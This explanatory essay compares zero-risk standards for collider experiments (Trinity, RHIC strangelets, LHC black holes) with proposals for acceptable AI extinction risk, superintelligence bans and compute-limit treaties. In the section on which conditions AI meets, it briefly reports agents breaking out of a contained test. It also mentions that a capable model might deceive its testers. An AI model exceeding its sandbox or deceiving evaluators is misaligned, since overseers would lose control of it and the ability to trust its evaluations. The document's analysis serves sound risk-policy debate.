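Hans Bethe, who headed the theory division at Los Alamos, also reasoned, in an article that the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists put online in 2020, that nuclei near a bomb would react less often than nuclei inside a star. Even in the sun, the reactions are so slow that they would take several million years to use up the carbon. By the time of the Trinity test, physicists were confident enough to joke about the danger. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) describes Enrico Fermi taking bets, hours beforehand, on whether the test would destroy the world.

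### Compton's "three in a million"

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, who had run one of the bomb project's laboratories. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton had decided that the project should continue only if the chance of igniting the air or sea was less than three in a million. Buck reported that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives the figure as one in three million, about nine times smaller, but Kent and others give three in a million.

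Bethe rejected any such number. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that when another physicist repeated it in 1975, Bethe replied that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 2000 he told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Bethe had once been less absolute, however, and Time reported him telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

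Kent could not see how any meaningful calculation would have produced Compton's figure, but he found no sign that Compton had ever corrected Buck. The figure is therefore useless as an estimate of the danger, though it may indicate how much risk a senior scientist was willing to accept in wartime. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, so Compton apparently held both an absolute principle and a numerical limit.

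### The strangelet scare at Brookhaven

Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was built to smash gold nuclei together at close to the speed of light. In 1999, after press reports that it might destroy the Earth, the laboratory's director asked a group of physicists to review the possible disasters. They focused mainly on strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that contain strange quarks as well as the two lighter kinds found in ordinary nuclei.

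A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb positively charged nuclei. It might keep growing until it had consumed the planet, leaving a ball about 100 meters in radius. Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, explained that this could happen only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it lasted long enough to do harm, the stable form were negatively charged, and a collision produced such a lump. They thought each of these unlikely, especially the last, because a heavy-ion collision is far too hot.

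*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) quotes the physicists Sheldon Glashow and Richard Wilson, who described the danger as a similar chain of "ifs". But they thought repeating the word "unlikely" was not enough when the whole planet was at stake, so the reviewers looked for evidence that did not depend entirely on theory.

### What the Moon's survival proves

Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and some are heavy nuclei. They have struck the Moon, which has no atmosphere to block them, for billions of years. If collisions like those at RHIC made dangerous strangelets, a strangelet should have consumed the Moon by now.

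Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei in cosmic rays had hit iron nuclei on the Moon about 10²⁸ times (a one followed by 28 zeros). Most strangelets would break apart as they plowed through the lunar soil, so the team assumed that only one in a million would survive. That leaves the equivalent of 10²² trials. If p is the chance that a collision makes a dangerous strangelet, then

expected number of surviving strangelets on the Moon = 10²² × p

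The Moon is still there, so the team took this number to be less than one, which puts p below 10⁻²². RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so

chance of disaster at RHIC < 2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁻²² = 2 × 10⁻¹¹

or one in 50 billion. This calculation treats iron as a fair substitute for gold and counts collisions at lower energies than RHIC's. The team had reasons for both choices, since theory suggested that lower energies were more likely to make strangelets. Without them, the bound becomes much weaker or disappears.

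| Collisions counted on the Moon | Equivalent trials | Upper bound on the chance of disaster at RHIC |
|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²² | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 2 × 10¹¹ | None |

These bounds are optimistic. Kent pointed out that if the expected number of dangerous strangelets produced on the Moon were one, there would still be a 37% chance of none. Using the 95% confidence standard behind the rule of three would make each bound three times weaker.

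The Moon argument also has a gap. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so any strangelet it produced would move at high speed and probably break apart. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge almost at rest and survive. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, therefore considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift into gas clouds, end up inside new stars and destroy them in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, which limits the chance of disaster at RHIC to about 2 × 10⁻⁸ (one in 50 million) over ten years.

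This argument fails if strangelets last long enough to do harm on Earth but decay before a star forms. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that, under the worst assumptions, observations alone could not provide a fully satisfactory limit. They considered those assumptions contrived and rested their case mainly on theory.

### Kent's objection

The first version of the Brookhaven review was more reassuring than its numbers justified, describing bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 on the chance of destroying the Earth as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent thought no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1-in-10,000 bound. After he complained, the reviewers refined their calculation, which tightened the bounds tenfold, and withdrew the phrase. They added that they were not trying to decide how much risk was acceptable.

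Kent multiplied each bound by the world's population, then about six billion. Dar and colleagues' limit of 2 × 10⁻⁸ allows for 120 deaths on average, and the weakest bound in the revised Brookhaven review allows for 60,000. Kent doubted that any government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people. Dar and colleagues had claimed that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but by their own figures, a run that long could be expected to produce one dangerous strangelet.

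Kent then asked what limit would match existing policy. British guidelines for radioactive waste set a limit of one in a million a year for accidents that would typically kill fewer than ten people. Applying the same standard to the world's population gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, and counting future generations could lower it to 10⁻²². The strongest of the Moon bounds, spread over ten years, is about 2,000 times higher than the 10⁻¹⁵ limit.

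De Rújula called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the global population. Some people at the laboratories preferred to compare the risk with the chance of an asteroid causing human extinction, roughly one in a billion a year. Dar and colleagues' bound is about twice that. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one.

Kent was right about the bounds, and De Rújula's reply doesn't explain why 120 expected deaths should be negligible. But Kent did not show that RHIC was dangerous. He stressed that the bounds were upper limits and that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was correct. His stronger complaint was that the government, as he understood it, had approved RHIC partly on the basis of the original review, which Brookhaven's website still linked to in April 2003.

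### Black holes at CERN

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised a different fear, because some theories of gravity suggested that it might produce microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody had ever observed. A 2003 CERN study found "no basis for any conceivable threat", according to Physics World, but two critics later sued in Hawaii to stop the collider from starting.

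In 2008 *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, by Giddings and Mangano, set out a case that did not depend on Hawking radiation alone:

- Several physical theories imply that the black holes would decay quickly.
- If they did not decay, known physics suggests that they would keep any electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, and the Earth is still here.
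- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it or would already have consumed white dwarfs. Astronomers can see white dwarfs that have survived for more than a billion years.

*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) used the same kind of evidence to conclude that the LHC was safe. CERN Courier reported that a panel of five outside scientists endorsed the approach, and the 20 members of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee unanimously approved the conclusion. Mangano helped write both papers, so they were not independent.

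None of the physicists published a probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) found only one figure, less than 10⁻⁴⁰, which Mangano mentioned in a talk.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Nobody should take a number like 10⁻⁴⁰ at face value, because the argument behind it might contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this with a standard formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

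P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is all that a safety report can estimate. Suppose a report puts it at one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

or about one in a million, a thousand times the reported risk. If the report had claimed 10⁻⁴⁰, or zero, the answer would still be about one in a million.

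Errors are common enough for this to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Dar and colleagues' argument has around 30 steps, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. In 1954 bomb designers at Los Alamos predicted that the Castle Bravo test would yield 4 to 8 megatons. It yielded 15, because their model left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Kent himself doubled one of the Brookhaven bounds by mistake and didn't correct it until 2015. The legal article *The Black Hole Case* (2009) gives the same doubled figure.

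Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, argued that the Earth's survival is biased evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because people can only live on a planet that has survived. They used the ages of planets to derive a new bound on the risk, but *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* claims that their derivation contains a fundamental error. The survival of distant stars is less biased evidence, because people could live to see those stars destroyed.

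The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), which Ord and colleagues admit is very hard to estimate. Most mistakes in a safety argument do not mean the experiment is dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe after a failed argument is one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the total risk stays at about one in a billion. The formula therefore shows that the LHC's safety could not be known to 40 decimal places, but not that the LHC was dangerous.

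The best protection against a flawed safety argument is to have other, independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano's layers of argument work this way, though not perfectly, since a mistake about gravity could affect more than one of them.

### Which of these conditions AI meets

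In these cases, zero risk meant that a physical argument was strong enough for experts to stop assigning a probability. Compton and Mangano gave their figures in conversation, not in a safety report. Zero in this sense is coherent, but outsiders cannot easily check it, and it is only as reliable as the experts' understanding of the physics.

The physicists could rely on laws that others had tested for decades. AI developers know every calculation their models perform, but they have no comparable theory that predicts what a more capable model will be able to do or how it will behave. Some researchers hope to fill this gap with mathematical proofs of safety.

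There is also no natural record of superintelligence to consult. The closest substitute is the record of earlier AI models, but they were less capable than a superintelligence would be, whereas some cosmic ray collisions have higher energies than the LHC can reach.

AI developers come closest to meeting the third condition, a single defined experiment. A training run has a planned size and end, much like RHIC's ten years of gold collisions. But a released model faces situations nobody can list in advance, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during what was supposed to be a contained test. Developers could make a stronger case for one model on an isolated computer than for frontier AI in general.

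The possibility of a flawed safety argument is also more worrying for AI. A dangerous strangelet would have been an unexpected by-product of RHIC, and could have formed only if several unlikely things were true. A company trying to build superintelligence intends to create the thing whose safety is in question. If its safety argument were wrong, a disaster might require fewer unlikely conditions, so P(X|not A) would probably be higher.

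Some lessons from the physics experiments do not depend on known laws or a natural record. Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and wanted experts with no stake in it to take part in the debate. Ord and colleagues suggested that one team should assess the risk while another tries to prove the danger is real. An AI company could do all of this before its next training run.

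## Calls for zero acceptable probability of AI-caused extinction

Kent, the critic of the collider reviews, wanted the debate about acceptable risk to come before the experiment. With AI, much of the public heard about the risk only after companies had spent years building the systems. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and his resignation post helped set off what Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called an online panic. Millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely discuss odds of 10%, 20% or more that the technology will end in catastrophe. The best-known critics of AI companies usually ask for something other than zero risk, though demanding zero is a natural response to such odds.

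### Who asks for zero

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, asks for a very strict limit on the probability of extinction, but not zero. In an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he took one in ten million a year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown and concluded that an acceptable chance of extinction "has got to be one in 100 million [to] one ...". PC Gamer quotes him testifying that the level people would accept is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". He also told NDTV that governments should "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence".

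Russell added in the interview that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That multiple implies a current risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, roughly equivalent to a 10% chance spread evenly over a century. Heads of AI companies put the chance of catastrophe at 10% to 25%, according to the same article. If most of the danger falls within the next ten years, Russell's multiple is at least ten times too low.

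Other critics object to a large risk without saying how small it would have to be. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development, asks readers of its page *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* whether they would board a test flight if engineers estimated a 14% chance of a crash. Almost everyone would refuse, but their refusal wouldn't show whether a one-in-a-million chance is acceptable.

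The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is known for much gloomier forecasts. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by MIRI's Collman, Rogero and Brewer, argues that disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with today's understanding. Yet the paper calls for companies to halt an approach when its estimated risk "exceeds expected benefits", which is not a zero-tolerance standard because it weighs benefits.

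*On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, comes closest to literally demanding zero risk. It urges people to decide that "from now on, human extinction can not be risked", but makes exceptions for AI that convincingly lowers the overall risk of extinction and for some risk taken to avoid a fate worse than extinction, such as permanent rule by a totalitarian state. After a reader pointed out that other paths to extinction already exist, the writer changed the title and agreed that the better question might be whether it is reasonable to increase the probability of extinction.

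In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) judges the present risk to be well into double-digit percentages and far too high. But he writes that "there is no way we can bring risk down to zero". He borrows the term "Faust parameter" from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who uses it for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept from AI and puts his own at 2%. Häggström says only that his own is far below current risk levels.

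### What the polls asked

None of these critics demands exactly zero without exceptions. Some members of the public may, but the available polls didn't measure how many.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025, comes closest to asking how much risk people would tolerate. It reports that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is "proven safe and controllable", or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI. "Proven safe" could mean anything from no risk to the kind of evidence a new medicine needs. About three-quarters of respondents also wanted AI regulated "like pharmaceuticals". Drug regulators accept side effects, so many of these people may be asking for strong evidence and a small risk rather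 than none.

Other surveys asked how likely extinction is. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026, in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked people how likely AI was to cause extinction in the next decade or two, using a slider from 0% to 100% that started at 0%. A later question offered four policies, from speeding up AI progress to pausing it indefinitely. These answers don't show how much risk people would accept, since someone who chose 10% and then voted to slow down might accept a risk of 5%, or none.

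Surveys of experts measure the risk that researchers expect, not the risk they consider acceptable. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey in which between 41.2% and 51.4% of the researchers who answered, depending on the wording of the question, put the chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment above 10%.

### The developers' missing number

A company that releases a model accepts some chance of harm, whether or not it states a number. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) distinguished two kinds of limit a company could set. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving useful help to a person who wants to make a biological weapon. A risk threshold states how likely and how severe a harm the company will tolerate. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure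 that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At the time, AI companies had begun to set capability thresholds but did not appear to have clear risk thresholds.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, reviewed the published frameworks of 12 companies and likewise found that none stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI counted harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it did not say what probability of such harm it would accept. xAI gave a figure for misuse, more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, but none for losing control of an AI. Google DeepMind expressly declined to set criteria for acceptable risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals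 their developers did not intend.

The researchers scored the companies against a scheme that one of the researchers had helped devise, and another scheme might have produced more favorable scores. But Collman and his co-authors also looked for a stated level of acceptable risk in five companies' frameworks and found none.

There are respectable reasons for the silence. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts have not agreed on how to model these risks, so any estimate would be easy to attack. Koessler and her co-authors warned that a numerical limit could also tempt companies to produce low estimates. They recommended that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding what to release. Ideally, regulators would choose the risk threshold. This advice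 is sensible, but it still requires someone to choose a number, which critics who say "zero" have at least done.

### A loss nobody could correct

The simplest argument for zero is that extinction would kill everyone alive, leave nobody to learn from the mistake and prevent all later generations from existing. Häggström cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10¹⁶ people (ten thousand trillion) could still live on Earth. If all those people count, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of ten billion lives, compared with 8,000 if only people now alive count.

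This is a powerful argument for a tiny limit, but it cannot justify a limit of zero. If the loss is finite, a small enough probability makes the expected loss smaller than a given benefit. Treating the loss as infinite would justify zero, but any chance of extinction would then be infinitely bad, and a chance of 1 in 10³⁰ would count as equal to a coin toss. Häggström is wary of multiplying very small probabilities by very large losses, and thinks decision theorists have not settled when doing so is valid.

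Some supporters of an absolute rule avoid the multiplication. Jackson and colleagues note that the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines treat some risks as intolerable in principle, to be prohibited rather than managed. But those treaties prohibit named weapons, so they are a better precedent for prohibiting conduct than for a rule about probability.

### The repeated gamble

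The LessWrong essay relies on a different argument. Someone who accepts a small risk of extinction for a good reason will probably meet another good reason later, and then another. If each gamble has the same chance p of causing extinction, and the gambles are independent, the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)^n. Hence

chance of extinction = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 0.1% and n at 100, the chance of survival is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the chance of extinction is about 9.5%, almost a hundred times the risk of a single gamble.

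| Risk each time | Number of gambles | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 50% |
| 2% | 35 | 51% |
| 1 in 100 million | 100 | 1 in a million |

Häggström warns against misusing Aaronson's 2% limit on extinction risk, which Aaronson meant to cover AI development as a whole. If OpenAI applied the limit to a single model, it could apply it again to the next, and so could Anthropic and Google. If each release carried a 2% risk, the cumulative probability of extinction would exceed 50% after a few dozen releases.

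The arithmetic is right, but it supports a limit on the total risk, which would rule out an endless series of equal gambles without banning the first. Suppose governments agreed that all future AI models together could carry a risk of extinction of no more than 0.1%. A hundred models could each carry a hundredth of that risk, and then releases would have to stop. Alternatively, if the first gamble carried a risk of 0.1% and each later one were half as risky as the one before, the total would never exceed 0.2%, however many followed.

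The essay anticipates this kind of reply and argues that a person who is willing to draw the line later will keep finding reasons to move it, so the line has to be drawn now. Earlier zero-tolerance rules offer some support for this claim about how people behave. The Delaney Clause withstood White House pressure over two lipstick dyes because the FDA had no power to call a small risk acceptable. But a line at zero can also move, as it did when Congress suspended the same rule for saccharin once enough people wanted the product.

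A commenter on the essay disputes its assumption that the gambles go on forever. A laboratory that built a safe superintelligence might use it to prevent later dangers, which would end the series. That would make a single large gamble more attractive than the formula implies, provided the laboratory is right about what its machine would do. The formula also applies to not building AI. If a world without AI has a 0.1% chance of extinction each year from other causes, its risk over a century is 9.5%.

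### Why a literal zero fails

Häggström points out that a person who crosses a street has some chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world war. He puts the chance above 1 in 10³⁰, which is negligible but not zero. A rule against any probability of extinction would therefore forbid crossing the street, and also staying at home. It would forbid building AI and also refusing to build it, since AI might have prevented a pandemic or a nuclear war. A literal zero standard is incoherent because it forbids every option and so gives no guidance.

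An obvious correction is to choose whichever option has the lowest probability of extinction and consider other things only to break ties. Philosophers call this lexical priority, because a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. Suppose a government can spend a billion dollars either on vaccines that will save 100,000 lives or on a telescope that will reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in 10¹⁵. Under this rule, the government would have to buy the telescope, even though it would save on average only 0.000008 of a life among people now alive, or ten lives if Bostrom's future generations count.

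Ties would almost never occur, so lives, freedom and money would almost never count. The vaccines would also change the chance of extinction by a tiny amount in an unknown direction. Officials who followed the rule honestly would spend their time arguing about differences that nobody could measure.

A zero rule for AI alone avoids deciding every choice this way, but it can waste effort on eliminating the last fraction of one risk. Suppose a billion dollars could either remove the final one-in-a-billion chance that an AI system causes extinction or reduce the chance of extinction from an engineered virus by one in a million. Spending the money on the virus would do a thousand times as much good. This holds whether or not future generations count, because both options prevent the same kind of loss.

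Many people are drawn to the less effective choice in cases like this, a tendency psychologists call zero-risk bias. In a 1993 experiment, Jonathan Baron and two colleagues asked people to rank three plans for cleaning up two waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Two plans prevented six cases. The third prevented only five but eliminated all four at the second site, and 42% of respondents ranked it above at least one of the more effective plans.

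The preference for zero risk can be reasonable, because a town that has removed a hazard completely can stop monitoring it and no longer has to trust anyone's estimate. The experiment also concerned countable cases of cancer, so it doesn't settle how people should treat extinction. But it does give a reason to be suspicious of a plan that is popular because it promises zero risk, especially if the promise covers only one of several dangers.

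### Bostrom's case for accepting a large risk

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues for accepting a high risk of extinction from AI, which surprised many readers because Bostrom had helped make that risk a serious subject. The paper is partly a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who want superintelligence banned worldwide because they consider disaster almost certain. Bostrom also rejects Russell's comparison of AI development to Russian roulette, because a person who refuses to play roulette goes on living, whereas about 170,000 people already die every day, and superintelligence might cure the diseases and aging that kill most of them. He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation.

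His simplest model assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence went well, medicine might keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, whose chance of dying is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it increases average life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

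which is true for any x below about 97%.

That figure depends on how much longer people would live. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%. But a life expectancy of 1,400 years is so long that the limit would still be about 25% even if a safe superintelligence had only a 1% chance of achieving it and people otherwise lived 40 more years, as before.

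Bostrom then adds the option of delaying the launch while researchers make the technology safer. Delay makes the launch less dangerous, but some people die before they can benefit. His refinements include a preference for earlier benefits and an aversion to gambling with one's life. Few people, for example, would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Under many assumptions, the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years, because researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system. If the initial danger is extreme and safety research makes almost no progress, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

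These timing models appear to overstate the harm of a short delay. They use a constant death rate of 2.5% a year (1 in 40), which gives the right life expectancy. But 170,000 deaths a day is about 0.8% of the world's population a year. A delay of two or three years would therefore lead to about a third as many deaths as the models predict.

A more important limitation is that Bostrom counts only people alive now. According to an introduction to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he had planned a second analysis, aimed at reducing the risk of extinction, but left it for future work that "might never get done". The paper cites his 2003 finding that very long delays can be best if future generations count. He also writes that the analysis "does not on its own imply particular policy recommendations", and he lists ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving the work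 into secret military programs. The 97% figure is the level of risk at which launching stops increasing life expectancy in one simple model, not his view of an acceptable risk.

Critics doubt that people who cite the paper will preserve the distinction. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader predicted that people would quote it in favor of speeding up AI development and fall back on its caveats when challenged. The reply was that the focus on existing people was admittedly not the correct view overall, but was worth studying as one part of a more complex view. Häggström was not satisfied, and argued in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom must take responsibility for choosing which half of the analysis to publish first.

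Häggström also thinks the model misdescribes what living people want. Many care about their descendants and about humanity's survival, and he guesses, plausibly, that the average person would not accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. Patients consent to surgery, and he thinks a solid majority of the world's population should likewise have to consent before anyone builds superintelligence.

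Bostrom's argument implies that a zero rule could cause deaths by delaying superintelligence. If superintelligence would prevent most deaths, and only living people matter, a year's delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A year of safety research might well achieve that for someone who thinks the chance is 20%, but no amount of research could for someone who thinks it is 0.1%, because the whole risk is smaller than the required reduction. People who count future generations would wait much longer in both cases. An older analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity. It also found that selfish decision-makers who want to survive should be willing to take larger gambles, which is an argument against letting AI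 companies set the limit.

### Repairing the rule

A supporter of zero might respond to the street-crossing problem by forbidding only risks that people add deliberately, which would exclude asteroids. But someone who has read Häggström and then crosses a street is knowingly adding a risk, so the rule has to specify which acts count. If it covers only people who intend to cause extinction, it permits everything AI companies do. To be useful, it has to name an activity, such as building superintelligence, which makes it a prohibition by conduct.

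A ban on adding any risk of extinction is coherent, but it forbids taking a small new risk to remove a larger existing one. For example, a spacecraft that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it, so the ban would rule out the spacecraft even if it made extinction much less likely.

The LessWrong essay's own repair avoids that result by forbidding only a net increase in the chance of extinction. Let b be the chance of extinction from other causes if nobody builds the AI, c the chance from those causes if somebody does, and a the chance that the AI itself causes extinction. For small probabilities, the rule permits the AI if

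a + c ≤ b

Because c can't be less than zero, a can't be greater than b. If other dangers have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing extinction this century, an AI that removed them all could add a risk of at most 1 in 1,000. Aaronson's 2% would meet the rule only if the other dangers posed a risk of at least 2%. A commenter on the essay considers the risk of literal extinction from anything except AI vanishingly small for the foreseeable future. If that is right, the rule is almost as strict as one that allows no risk from AI.

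This version is probably closest to what most people mean when they say nobody should gamble with human survival. It would let AI developers weigh the extinction risk from AI against reductions in other extinction risks, but not against a cure for cancer or faster economic growth. It also needs a minimum below which risks don't count, because otherwise a minuscule extinction risk would be enough to forbid some everyday acts, such as crossing a street.

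Its weak point is the comparison with a world where nobody builds the AI. A company can argue that its rivals will build superintelligence anyway, so its own project adds little or no risk. If ten companies reason this way, each can pass the test while together they create the whole danger. Stelling and colleagues found a version of this reasoning in the frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic, which let the companies judge their safeguards partly against what competitors were doing. The essay's exception for fates worse than extinction has the same weakness, since an American company can always say that the alternative is a Chinese dictatorship with superintelligence. The rule works only if the comparison is with a world where all the companies stop, which no single company can bring about.

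The simplest repair is to read "zero" as "negligible." Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year is a familiar kind of de minimis standard. It is coherent, and if the world kept to it for a century, the total risk would be about one in a million. But people who agree that the risk should be negligible may disagree enormously about the number. Russell's limit allows about 80 expected deaths a year among people now alive, and is ten million times higher than the limit Kent derived for physics experiments from British rules on radioactive waste.

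Treating zero as negligible also loses the main practical advantage of an absolute rule, which is that nobody has to estimate the risk. A developer would have to show that its risk was below the limit, and its safety argument might contain a mistake. In the worked example for the physics experiments, the chance of such a mistake alone added a risk of one in a million, 100 times Russell's limit for a whole year. Häggström thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release a model. He doubts that their current tests could do so, because no finite set of tests covers everything a released model will encounter, and a capable enough model might deceive its testers.

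## Bills and treaties to prohibit superintelligence

A legislature can avoid arguing about the size of a risk by banning the activity that creates it. Under such a ban, a prosecutor has to prove that a company built the banned system, not that the system was likely to kill anyone. The Delaney Clause likewise spared the FDA from estimating an additive's risk, but officials still had to decide whether the additive belonged to the banned class. Lawmakers who want to ban superintelligence have a harder task, because they must define a class that may not have any members yet.

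### The 2025 statement

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A draft bill on data centers from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes this demand and names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its supporters.

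The two requirements are release conditions, things that someone must show or do before a ban ends. The draft bill also quotes a 2023 open letter that asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. A six-month pause can end on schedule even if nobody has learned anything. The 2025 statement sets no date, so the ban would last until both conditions were met. Superintelligence would still be illegal if the public did not want it, even if every expert considered it safe.

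This ban can begin without a risk estimate, but lifting it requires one, because scientists can't agree that a technology is safe without some view of how dangerous it is. The statement does not specify how small the risk must be. "Safely" need not mean zero risk, and the Supreme Court's benzene decision suggests that American judges would not read the word that way.

### What a treaty would forbid

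A statement is not binding, and a ban in one country does not stop development in others. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary by researchers at MIRI, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It argues that the dangers of much more powerful AI, including wars and new biological weapons, might justify slowing or stopping progress for decades.

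Inspectors under this treaty would count the arithmetic operations used to train a model, so they would not have to recognize a superintelligence. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Developers could use between 10²² and 10²⁴ if they declared the work and accepted monitoring. A lower cap of 10²³ would apply to further training of an existing model.

To enforce these limits, governments would find the world's AI chips and put any group more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, under monitoring. An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps half that in a long training run. Sixteen of them would therefore reach the banned level after

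10²⁴ ÷ (16 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds

or about four years. One small unmonitored group is not much of a threat, although somebody with many hidden groups could connect them. The hardest chips to find would be those that companies had already sold before the treaty began, and the draft describes several ways to look for them.

A limit on operations also becomes looser as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Suppose the number of operations needed to reach a given ability halves every year. A model that takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²⁴ in three years, which the treaty would allow. This is the reverse of the Delaney Clause, whose fixed limit of zero became stricter as instruments improved. MIRI's draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI toward superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. The research ban is much harder to police,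 because developing a new idea takes very little electricity compared with running a data center, which uses as much as a town.

Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, a British nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, told The Epoch Times that countries should first ban superintelligence at home. They should then negotiate an agreement to halt it everywhere and to "monitor and restrict precursor technologies", according to California Insider. The group's 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*, aimed to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years, partly by licensing powerful models. Miotti defines superintelligence by what it could do to a country, such as compromise national security without human help, whereas MIRI's limits are based on computing power. His definition is closer to what people fear, but inspectors could check MIRI's limits much more easily by counting chips.

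### The American bill

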